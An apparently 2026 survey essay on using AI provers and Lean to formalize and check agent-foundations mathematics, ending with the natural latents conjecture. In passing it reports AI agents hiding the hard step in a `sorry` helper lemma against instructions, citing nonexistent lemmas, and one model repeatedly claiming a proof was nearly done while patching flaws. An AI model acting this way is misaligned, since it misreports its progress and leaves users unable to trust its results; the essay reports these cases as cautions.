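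Leaving the translation to AI introduces more errors. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), Meek, Ge and colleagues used language models to compare three AI-written textbook formalizations with their sources. In the numerical analysis book, a subject that Mathlib barely covers, 42% of the statements diverged from the text, although the project contained no `sorry` and no added axiom. The other two projects, in better-covered subjects, had rates of 25% and 18%. The 25% is the least reliable figure, because most of it comes from comparing the Lean code with that system's own summaries of the text. When two of the researchers regraded 20 verdicts on the numerical analysis book, they agreed with 18, and the other two had marked faithful statements as divergent, so the 42% is probably a little high. Some statements had gained hypotheses, and others covered only part of the original. One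 theorem about matrices of every size had become seven theorems, one for each size from 1 to 7. Agent foundations also relies on many objects that Mathlib lacks, so the 42% rate is the most relevant of the three.

Writing the formal statement can be harder for a model than proving it. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 143 theorems from recent conferences in theoretical computer science, a field close to agent foundations. Claude Opus 5, the best model at both tasks, proved 28.7% of the theorems when given an expert-checked formal statement, but wrote a correct formal statement from the English for only 11.2%, with eight attempts at each task. The true figure for statements may be higher, because the test counts a statement as correct only if an automatic search can prove it equivalent to the expert-checked version.

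A correct formalization can still have poor definitions. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, wrote the statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. Nine working days later they had about 5,000 lines that compiled with no `sorry`. One of the two, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code and judged 61 of the agent's 62 new definitions poor. One definition only renamed the condition "$n$ is less than the dimension of $X$", and another duplicated a Mathlib definition under a misleading name. The agent revised the code for two more weeks. It addressed specific complaints well, but its definitions did not noticeably improve.

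None of this made the theorem false. Its statement uses only definitions already in Mathlib, and Ilin and Nugent point out that this kept the agent from inventing a definition that would make the theorem trivial. A theorem about corrigibility cannot have that protection, since Mathlib has no definition of a corrigible agent. Someone has to write one, and this agent was worst at writing definitions. This is a single case, using models from the spring of 2026, but it suggests that people should write the main definitions themselves or at least read them line by line.

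### Checking a statement, in order

The first check on a definition is to prove a few simple consequences that anyone who understands the concept would expect. For example, a corrigible agent should work as long as nobody presses the button. The polynomial $x + 1$ should count as having odd coefficients, and an attempt to prove this would have exposed the faulty definition at once. Tests and basic facts of this kind make up 36% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. They catch errors in edge cases such as zero or the empty set. But tests of the form "every corrigible agent does such and such" miss contradictions. The broken `CorrigibleAgent` passes all of them because no agent can satisfy its definition.

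The next step is therefore to give one example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions together, which shows that the theorem is not vacuous. Separate examples for separate assumptions would not reveal a conflict between them. The example should also be a case the theorem is meant to cover. An agent with only one available action meets many definitions of corrigibility but is uninformative. For some concepts, such as logical inductors (discussed in a later section), the existence of an example is itself a major theorem. A definition with good examples can still be too weak. The repaired agent above has no action that blocks the button, so no theorem about it can address an agent that would try to do so.

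The next check is to give a prover both the statement and its negation. AlphaProof regularly attempts both across *Formal Conjectures*, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. A quick disproof often points to a missing condition, and a quick proof of a supposedly hard problem is just as suspicious. A useful variant keeps the assumptions and replaces the conclusion with `False`. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

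If the prover finds no problem with a formal statement, that is only weak evidence that the statement says what was meant. A vacuous theorem cannot be disproved, and a statement can be too easy for reasons the prover cannot use. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture, which concerns the number of countable models a logical theory can have, because its formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis. Lean's usual axioms neither prove nor refute that hypothesis, so a prover restricted to them could not have revealed the problem by finding the trivial proof.

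Once there is a proof, `#print axioms` lists the axioms it depends on, which exposes a `sorry` in a distant lemma or any claim the author postulated. According to the Lean Language Reference, recent versions also list a separate axiom for each calculation that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. But the list does not show assumptions built into the theorem itself. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) gives an example from algebra. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing nearly the whole paper and repaired gaps that several AI reviews had missed. A later check of the Lean code against the paper found that parts of the main theorem relied on assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own, and further work removed them.

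The next step is to replay the proof in an independent checker. Comparator, the tool recommended for high-risk cases, can run a proof through several separately written kernels, so a bug in one kernel is not enough to let a false proof through. It also compares every definition the statement uses with the trusted file, and rejects a solution that weakens `CorrigibleAgent` or changes the meaning of a symbol. But it would accept `harmless`, because the faulty definition is in the trusted file itself.

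Lean's *Comparator* also accepts trivial answers to "determine" problems, such as the `sInf` answer in the previous section, so its documentation requires a further check of every answer, possibly by a person. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* likewise requires a Lean expert to confirm the meaning of any statement not already in Mathlib. In one part of *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the first review sent back 11 of 14 sections that were already mechanically valid.

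The last check, independent double formalization, takes the most work. A second person who has not seen the Lean file formalizes the claim from the original text, and then someone proves the two versions equivalent. This happened with the natural latents conjecture, which a later section covers. The test used by Wang and colleagues automates the comparison by searching for a proof of each statement from the other.

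It matters what one compares. Any two theorems that already have proofs are equivalent in Lean, for the dull reason that both are true, so in this sense Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to $2 + 2 = 4$. The comparison should therefore cover the definitions and assumptions:

```lean
theorem definitions_agree (A : Agent) : Corrigible₁ A ↔ Corrigible₂ A := by
  sorry
```

Having two people formalize the same idea separately, then trying to prove their definitions equivalent, catches choices that either made without noticing. Suppose one gives the agent a single scale of values and the other lets the values depend on whether the shutdown button is pressed. The proof fails because no agent meets the first definition and some agents meet the second, so the two have to discuss which they meant.

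Double formalization misses errors that both versions share, which are likely if the same language model writes both. Meek and colleagues guarded against this with a check that takes less work. One model translated the Lean code back into English without seeing the textbook, and a model from a different family compared the translation with the original. Neither method corrects a mistake in the source. Erdős's own paper misstates Erdős problem 75, so two people who carefully formalized it from that paper would have agreed on the wrong question.

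## Running a prover and judging the odds

Once a formal statement has passed its checks, there are several ways to look for a proof. In 2026, people can give the Lean file to an agent and let it search, have a model find an argument in ordinary language and formalize it afterwards, or have a mathematician work with a general model for days or weeks and steer it. These approaches differ in cost and in how much people can learn from a failed attempt.

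### Searching from a formal statement

The best-documented system for unattended search is AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues built around the basic loop between a language model and Lean. The user marks the parts of the Lean file that the agent may edit. In the full version, ten subagents work on a problem at once and save their unfinished proofs in a shared database. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so its verdict doesn't show which attempts are promising. A cheaper model therefore ranks the attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess. The next sessions use these ratings to choose which attempts to build on.

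The parts the agent may edit can include a value as well as a proof. On one optimization problem, the team let the agent vary the step sizes of a known algorithm while searching for a proof that the algorithm converges quickly. The agent found a new schedule of step sizes and proved that, with this schedule, the error after $t$ steps is at most a constant times $1/t$. The same approach could apply to problems in agent foundations that ask for an agent or a bound with a given property.

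The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time, and gave up on a problem after 3,000 sessions. The agent solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. The team also tried 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. The agent first had to prove that each definition produced the right opening terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found were correctly stated and had no earlier proof.

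Afterwards the team ran simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems. The basic loop solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of them and about half as much on most of the others. Nobody ran it on the 344 problems the full agent hadn't solved, so its overall success rate is unknown. AlphaProof alone and the basic loop with smaller models both solved none of the nine, so the strength of the general model seems to matter most. This is good news for a small field, which can rent a strong model but couldn't train a specialized one.

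Ganguly and colleagues' public proof service proved 83.4% of benchmark statements in a first run, and restarting from saved partial work raised this to 94.2%. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a problem is too hard. A newer prover, *h1* (2026), proved eight targets from the *Formal Conjectures* repository, two of them after people had corrected the statements. One result is that nine particles with ten levels each can share a quantum state in which any four of them, taken alone, look completely random.

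When Nexus failed, its highest-rated attempts often had one of two faults. Some moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that reworded the target and ended in `sorry`, even when the agent was instructed not to do this. Others relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent attributed to the mathematical literature. Both faults are easy to find in a Lean file because every gap is marked with `sorry`. Mathematicians who worked with the agent found even failed attempts useful because they could go straight to the unproved steps.

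### Finding the argument first

Several of the largest results began as arguments in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the company produced the ten results it released on August 1, 2026. An unreleased model called Astra found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and Astra then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title published on the day of the release, gives under $2,000 for each result. Either figure would make the ten results cheap, but neither includes the cost of the manuscripts, the Lean proofs or the problems that Astra failed to solve.

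Formalizing a proof can take far more work than discovering it. An OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The task is much smaller when Mathlib has more of the needed background. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in a total of about 27,000 lines. A proof about reflective oracles could have the same problem as the unit distance proof, on a smaller scale, if it needed a more general fixed-point theorem than the one Lyu and Li formalized.

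Amateurs have used this approach too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, solved Erdős problem 728. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until an argument looked workable. Another AI system, Aristotle, then produced the Lean proof.

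### Steering a model

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most prominent case of a mathematician guiding a model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes the account by Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. Alpöge had Claude start with an easier version of the setting, then moved to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial.

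Steering also helps when the problem solved turns out not to be the one intended. Nexus solved a real-valued version of problem 57 on Ben Green's list, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on a three-element group. The team stated this formally, and the agent proved that it works. Someone in agent foundations would probably need several such rounds, because a first proof there will often show that the definition was too weak.

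*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and no paper. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before most of them could learn why. AI-written Lean proofs also tend to be hard to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib and found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, against 13% of Mathlib's. An unreadable proof can still support a safety guarantee if people can read the statement, but it is less useful to researchers who wanted to learn something about agents from it.

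### The record since 2024

AlphaProof earned its silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad on problems that people had already solved. The first claims about open problems came late in 2025 and needed correction. On Christmas morning Barreto announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. A solution to problem 728 followed on January 4, 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* calls it the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature.

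The unit distance counterexample of May 20 was the first historically important one. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among $n$ points in the plane can grow only barely faster than $n$. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs by using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within weeks mathematicians had improved the result, and a related method disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

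On July 19 Alpöge presented a counterexample, found by Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. The counterexample was hard to find but can be checked with just a calculation.

Astra's ten results followed on August 1. One was a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes, and for many years nobody knew whether every group is sofic. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) reports that the construction combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the earlier work, had been trying since 2019 to make that strategy work, and called Astra's combination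 creative. OpenAI withdrew its original statement that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

OpenAI released two central results in complexity theory in October 2026. The first, released on October 6 with a Lean version, was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) covers. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof needed a completely new construction. The second result, released on October 26, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation needed a faster algorithm, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that researchers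 posted simpler proofs within days. A later section covers what these results mean for a conjecture about heuristic arguments.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The next day, two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof with a statement of "full confidence", quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

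The newest of these results, from December 2, settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. Mathematicians already had such examples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a Lean proof about the wrong kind of space would have shown nothing new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition in the Lean statement back to Mathlib and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The proof uses only the usual three axioms, and three separate kernels accepted it.

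### How often attempts succeed

Successes alone don't give a success rate. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI has not published how many. In *Il Foglio*, the computer scientist Senén Barro compares the $2,000 figure to the price of a winning lottery ticket, from which no one can work out how many tickets the player bought.

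Epoch AI created its benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to supply the missing number. Thomas Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a full Lean proof or disproof. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. The table compares its results with the other published rates.

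| Problems and system | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems with a Lean statement, AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus | 44 of 492 | 8.9% |
| Open algebraic geometry problems, AlphaProof Nexus | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Bloom's 68 problems, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| Bloom's 68 problems, GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |

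The two solutions in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Repeated attempts with larger budgets brought the total to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Nexus's figure of a few hundred dollars also leaves out the failed searches, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that finding the tractable problems is itself a significant investment.

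Epoch AI also recorded that Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. It solved three others in only some attempts, and none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. With a fixed budget, trying many problems a few times each is therefore better than repeatedly trying one. These scores date from September 1, before the October to December results, and current models would probably do better.

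### How agent-foundations problems compare

The large results all settled problems with an agreed statement. Even a small ambiguity can mean redoing a proof. Nexus first proved Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) with one notion of density, then had to prove them again after people corrected the wording to another. In agent foundations, the only comparable open problems are those that are stated precisely, such as finding a bound on the length of Löbian proofs in a fixed proof system.

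Astra's results also drew on a large literature. Its theorem about quantum games extends a 2016 paper by Henry Yuen, and a key step in its sphere-packing bound had appeared in another 2016 paper. In August, Barro thought that AI systems do best when a problem is well defined and earlier work already contains the pieces of a solution. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that AI systems no longer strictly need those pieces, but having them probably still makes a problem easier. The literature of agent foundations is small, though work on some of its problems can draw on larger literatures: provability logic for program games, information theory for natural latents, and economics for coherence theorems. Work on corrigibility has less to draw on.

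A prover's odds also depend on the available techniques. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes clustered in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable steps. A finite coherence theorem fits that description well, but a theorem about logical inductors fits it badly because it combines computability, probability and proofs in arithmetic.

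Counterexamples are unusually common in the record. A single object settled each of the unit distance, Jacobian and invariant subspace problems, and two of Astra's five solutions on Bloom's list were disproofs. Many conjectures in agent foundations could also be refuted by a single example. The claim that every agent with certain properties accepts shutdown is false if one such agent resists. But whoever made the claim may well reply that they never meant to include that agent, and change the definition. The counterexample has then improved the definition without settling the original question. Nobody could reply that way to the invariant subspace counterexample, because the definition of a Hilbert space is not in dispute.

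The odds are also better for problems that few people have tried. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort. Most problems in agent foundations have had only a handful of serious attempts, so some are probably easy. Few people have tested the problem statements either, so a prover's first run is likely to reveal mistakes in them, along with any theorems it proves.

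This comparison has a serious weakness because companies chose the famous targets and published the successes. Traits shared by the solved problems may simply be traits of famous problems, and the failures, which might show the difference, are mostly unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that published successes do not reveal when models first became able to prove a result. Soon after OpenAI's August release, Alpöge ran Claude Fable on the same ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had five solutions within a day. At least some of the ten had therefore been within reach of an existing model, but nobody had obtained the proofs from it. The same could be true of problems in agent foundations, where AI has already proved the natural latents conjecture, the subject of the next section.

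A direct test would be more informative than any comparison of traits. Trying fifty exact statements once each, at $300 per attempt, would cost $15,000, plus the labor of writing and checking the statements.

### Automating the theory as well

A prover needs a conjecture to work on, and models have been weaker at supplying conjectures than at proving them. In an experiment from Wang and colleagues' FormalTCS benchmark, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol proposed new claims in theoretical computer science. One agent planned each claim, another wrote it in Lean, and a third discarded claims that seemed to lack novelty. Only six of the 64 resulting claims passed expert review and were proved. Most of the rest offered little that was new. Models proved the claims that passed expert review more easily than theorems from published papers, perhaps because models had also invented those claims.

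The main benchmark gives more reason for optimism about theorems from papers than its low scores alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone from a formal statement, proved 26.6% of the 143 theorems. But Wang and colleagues had used the same model to help write the reference proofs for all 143, which average 1,888 lines. For that work, the model had the original paper, a proof plan broken into lemmas, and experts who checked each step. With similar help, a model could probably formalize a large share of the many agent foundations results that have a published human proof. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

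Resolution, a new nonprofit, is betting on automating the whole process. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its interests include agent foundations and games between programs that read each other's code. The founders argue that theory makes more automation possible, because proofs help separate real progress from apparent progress when AI systems produce more research than people can read. They also plan to test theoretical ideas in experiments, since their theorems will describe simplified models of real AI systems.

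The founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at it than the best human researchers. They expect to rely on experienced people for this and to collect data that could train models to do better. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them, because mistakes of judgment can be very hard to catch. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion.

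## Natural latents: a conjecture proved by AI from bounty to Lean proof

The natural latents conjecture went through every stage described so far. It comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when two minds that model the same world must share concepts. They stated the conjecture exactly and offered money for a proof, then published an incorrect proof of their own. A year later, one of them obtained a correct proof in Lean from AI models.

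### Why two agents' concepts might translate

A latent variable is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain the data. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the temperature of a gas as an example. If you know the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, examining the molecules in one chunk tells you nothing more about a distant chunk. This property is called mediation. You can also work out the temperature from either chunk alone, a property called redundancy. A latent variable with both properties is called a natural latent.

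The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables $X$ and $Y$. Each explains the connection between $X$ and $Y$ with a latent that mediates between them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Alice's latent can be determined from $X$ alone or from $Y$ alone, so it is part of the information $X$ and $Y$ share. Bob's latent must contain all of that shared information because it mediates between $X$ and $Y$, so it determines Alice's.

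Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X$ itself as his latent, since $X$ trivially mediates between $X$ and $Y$, or he could use $Y$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, $X$ and $Y$ must each determine Alice's latent. In one of the cases that motivated the work, Bob is a person and Alice is an AI system.

The theorem requires each observable to determine the latent almost completely, and many plausible latents don't meet this condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the second adds little to it, but 1,000 rolls are too few to determine the tenth decimal place. The bias is therefore a stochastic natural latent, a weaker kind. An earlier paper by Wentworth and Lorell relied on this kind, and in the announcement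 of *Natural Latents* they recall that doing so put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything.

Stochastic latents have the advantage of being easier to find in data. Researchers can look for three variables, each of which makes the other two nearly independent. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was almost as good, researchers could search for stochastic latents and still use the theorem about translation.

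### The exact statement

Two standard quantities from information theory, both measured in bits, are enough to state the conjecture. $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once you know $B$. $I(A;B \mid C)$ is how much $A$ reveals about $B$ to someone who already knows $C$. The total stochastic error of a latent $\Lambda$ is

$$S(\Lambda) = I(X;Y \mid \Lambda) + I(Y;\Lambda \mid X) + I(X;\Lambda \mid Y).$$

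The first term is the mediation error and the other two are redundancy errors. The deterministic version replaces the redundancy terms with entropies:

$$D(\Gamma) = I(X;Y \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X) + H(\Gamma \mid Y).$$

Appending random noise to a latent leaves $S$ unchanged but raises $D$, because neither observable can predict the noise. The conjecture is that a single constant $C$ exists such that, for every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ over finitely many values, some function $\Gamma$ of $X$ and $Y$ satisfies $D(\Gamma) \le C \cdot S(\Lambda)$ for every latent $\Lambda$. In Lean it could take this form:

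```lean
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ (m n : ℕ) (P : Joint m n),
  ∃ g : Fin m × Fin n → ℕ, ∀ L : Latent m n,
    detError P g ≤ C * stochError P L
```

An author would first have to define `Joint`, `Latent` and the two error functions. `Joint m n` stands for the distributions in which $X$ has $m$ possible values and $Y$ has $n$, and `g` is the function $\Gamma$.

The position of `∃ C` matters a great deal, because the statement would be nearly trivial if $C$ could depend on the distribution. The hard part is finding one $C$ that works for all distributions. Suppose a stochastic latent for a given distribution has zero error. Then the table of probabilities for $X$ and $Y$ splits into blocks. Each value of $X$ and each value of $Y$ occurs in only one block, and $X$ and $Y$ are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic latent with zero error. If the smallest stochastic error is instead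 above zero, $C$ can be the smallest deterministic error divided by the smallest stochastic error.

### Two noisy bits

Let $X$ be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ that comes out wrong with probability 0.11. Someone who knows $X$ still has some uncertainty about $Y$:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}.$$

$Y$ on its own carries one bit, so $X$ and $Y$ share $I(X;Y) \approx 1 - 0.50 = 0.50$ bits.

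Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out that two kinds of deterministic latent are always available. The first is a constant, which each observable determines perfectly. It accounts for none of the dependence between $X$ and $Y$, so its mediation error is the whole of $I(X;Y)$. The second is a copy of $X$, which mediates perfectly and is determined by $X$, but knowing only $Y$ leaves uncertainty of $H(X \mid Y)$ about it. At a copying error rate of 0.11, the two latents have almost exactly the same total error. The copy has the smaller error when the rate is lower, and the constant does when it is higher.

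A noisy latent does better than both by the stochastic measure. When $X$ and $Y$ agree, it equals their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fair coin flip. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that their numerical search found this form to be best. The table gives the errors in bits.

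| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy given $X$ | Redundancy given $Y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of $X$ | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Noisy report (stochastic errors) | 0.070 | 0.1025 | 0.1025 | 0.275 |

No other function of $X$ and $Y$ has a total below 0.500 bits. The four possible pairs form a two-by-two grid, with a row for each value of $X$ and a column for each value of $Y$. If a latent takes different values on the two pairs in a row, that row is split, and someone who knows only $X$ cannot tell which value occurred. The same is true of columns and $Y$. Each split row or column adds 0.25 bits to the total. Any latent that isn't constant splits at least two of the four rows and columns, so its total is at least 0.500 bits.

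The best deterministic total is thus $0.500/0.275 \approx 1.82$ times the stochastic one, so $C$ has to be at least 1.82.

### A stronger version that is false

One person who later worked on the bound disliked adding the errors together. They wanted a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic latent and at most a constant multiple of its redundancy error. Claude Opus 5 used the same kind of noisy bits to show that this is impossible.

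Let the stochastic latent report $X$ with probability $r$ and otherwise leave a blank. With the 0.11 error rate, its mediation error is $0.50(1-r)$ and its redundancy error is $0.50r$. For $r = 0.01$ these are 0.495 and 0.005. The constant latent is ruled out because its mediation error of 0.50 exceeds the cap of 0.495. Every other function has a redundancy error of at least 0.50 by the grid argument, which is at least 100 times the stochastic latent's 0.005. In general the ratio is at least $1/r$, and $r$ can be as small as we like, so no constant factor works.

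This does not contradict the original conjecture, because the stochastic total is 0.50 for every $r$ and the constant latent achieves the same total. Unlike a function, a random latent can copy $X$ some of the time and give no information the rest of the time, so requiring an exact match on one of the errors puts functions at a disadvantage. Allowing that error to exceed the cap by any fixed amount also removes the counterexample, because the constant latent then qualifies once $r$ is small enough.

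### The bounty and the proof with a hole in it

Wentworth and Lorell posted a $500 bounty for the conjecture in April 2025. They originally required each error to be small separately. Given a stochastic latent with all three errors at most $\epsilon$, they wanted a deterministic one with errors of roughly $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$, for large $\epsilon$ as well as small.

An obvious strategy is to discard the noisy part of the latent. With a biased coin, one could keep only the first few binary digits of the bias. Each discarded digit makes the remainder easier to determine from either batch of flips, but leaves the two batches less independent given that remainder. A proof would have to show that some cutoff keeps both errors small for every distribution, and nobody managed to show this. One person who tried gave a sketch of the argument to Gemini, which couldn't complete it either.

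In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It has three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a new one drawn at random using only $X$. Once you know $X$, $Y$ then tells you nothing more about the latent, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. An earlier result of theirs was supposed to show that this resampling increases the other errors only by a small factor.
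2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising. The equations for such an optimum imply that any two latent values that can occur with the same value of $X$ make the same predictions.
3. Merge those values, which does no harm. $X$ now determines the latent.

Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves. Since it was gone, they set out to understand the proof and improve its constant. After about 20 hours they found that the resampling result was wrong.

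The error was in a Taylor approximation. The proof measured the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by KL divergence and approximated it in terms of the difference between their square roots, dropping terms of third order and above. This is safe if the difference is small compared with $P$ itself. But the proof made the difference small by scaling down most of the probabilities in both distributions together. If one outcome has probability $zp$ under $P$ and $zq$ under $Q$, the relative size of the dropped term is

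$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\sqrt{zq}-\sqrt{zp}}{\sqrt{zp}}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{p}}\right)^3 .$$

The $z$ cancels, so the term never shrinks, however small $z$ becomes.

They found the mistake because their numerical tests violated the bound. At first this looked like rounding error, since nearly all the probability was on a single outcome, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations and dismissed them as rounding error too. Exact arithmetic confirmed that the counterexample was real. With Lorell's help they strengthened it until the error grew without limit, in some cases using probabilities as small as $10^{-91}$.

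The counterexamples concerned only the resampling step, so they invalidated the proof but did not disprove the conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory at more than 80%. They considered changing how they measured error, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves that the step works with a different measure of distance. The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, because that theorem concerns deterministic latents from the start.

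### Evidence without a proof

By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood had good reasons to believe the conjecture but did not know how to prove it. For two-valued observables, the worst ratio they found was 1.82, from the example above. For three-valued ones, tens of hours of automated search gave ratios around 1.79. The larger searches were less reliable because the optimizer often got stuck on latents that were only locally optimal.

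They hoped to show that the stochastic error is always at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of $I(X;Y)$, $H(X \mid Y)$ and $H(Y \mid X)$. That would have finished the proof, since a constant or copying latent always achieves that minimum. A simple example rules out this bound. Let $X$ and $Y$ be strings of $2k$ random bits that share their first $k$ bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so the smallest stochastic error is zero, but all three quantities equal $k$ bits.

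Another attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The error of a mixture is at most the average error of its parts, but the proof needed a bound in the other direction. Known ways of reversing such inequalities gave a ratio that grew without limit.

The problem is hard even in the two-bit case, where the optimal amount of noise is a root of a degree-six polynomial whose coefficients contain degree-four polynomials. Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two."

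### The Lean proof

The conjecture took seven months to prove. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using frontier language models to formalize and prove it in Lean 4, and on August 11, 2026 he announced a complete proof with $C = 1771$. The theorem is stronger than the one he originally aimed for, because a single function $\Gamma$ works against every stochastic latent for a given distribution and the bound covers the sum of the errors.

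Someone else had tried much the same thing with Claude Fable. After two weeks of prompting in the background, the model claimed a similar result, also with a large constant. The user didn't trust the argument and asked for a Lean version. For a week, the model found and repaired flaws dozens of times while repeatedly reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions, and the user gave up. It was unclear how much of the argument was valid. This attempt may have been closer to Lorell's than it looks, but only Lorell's produced a file that Lean accepts.

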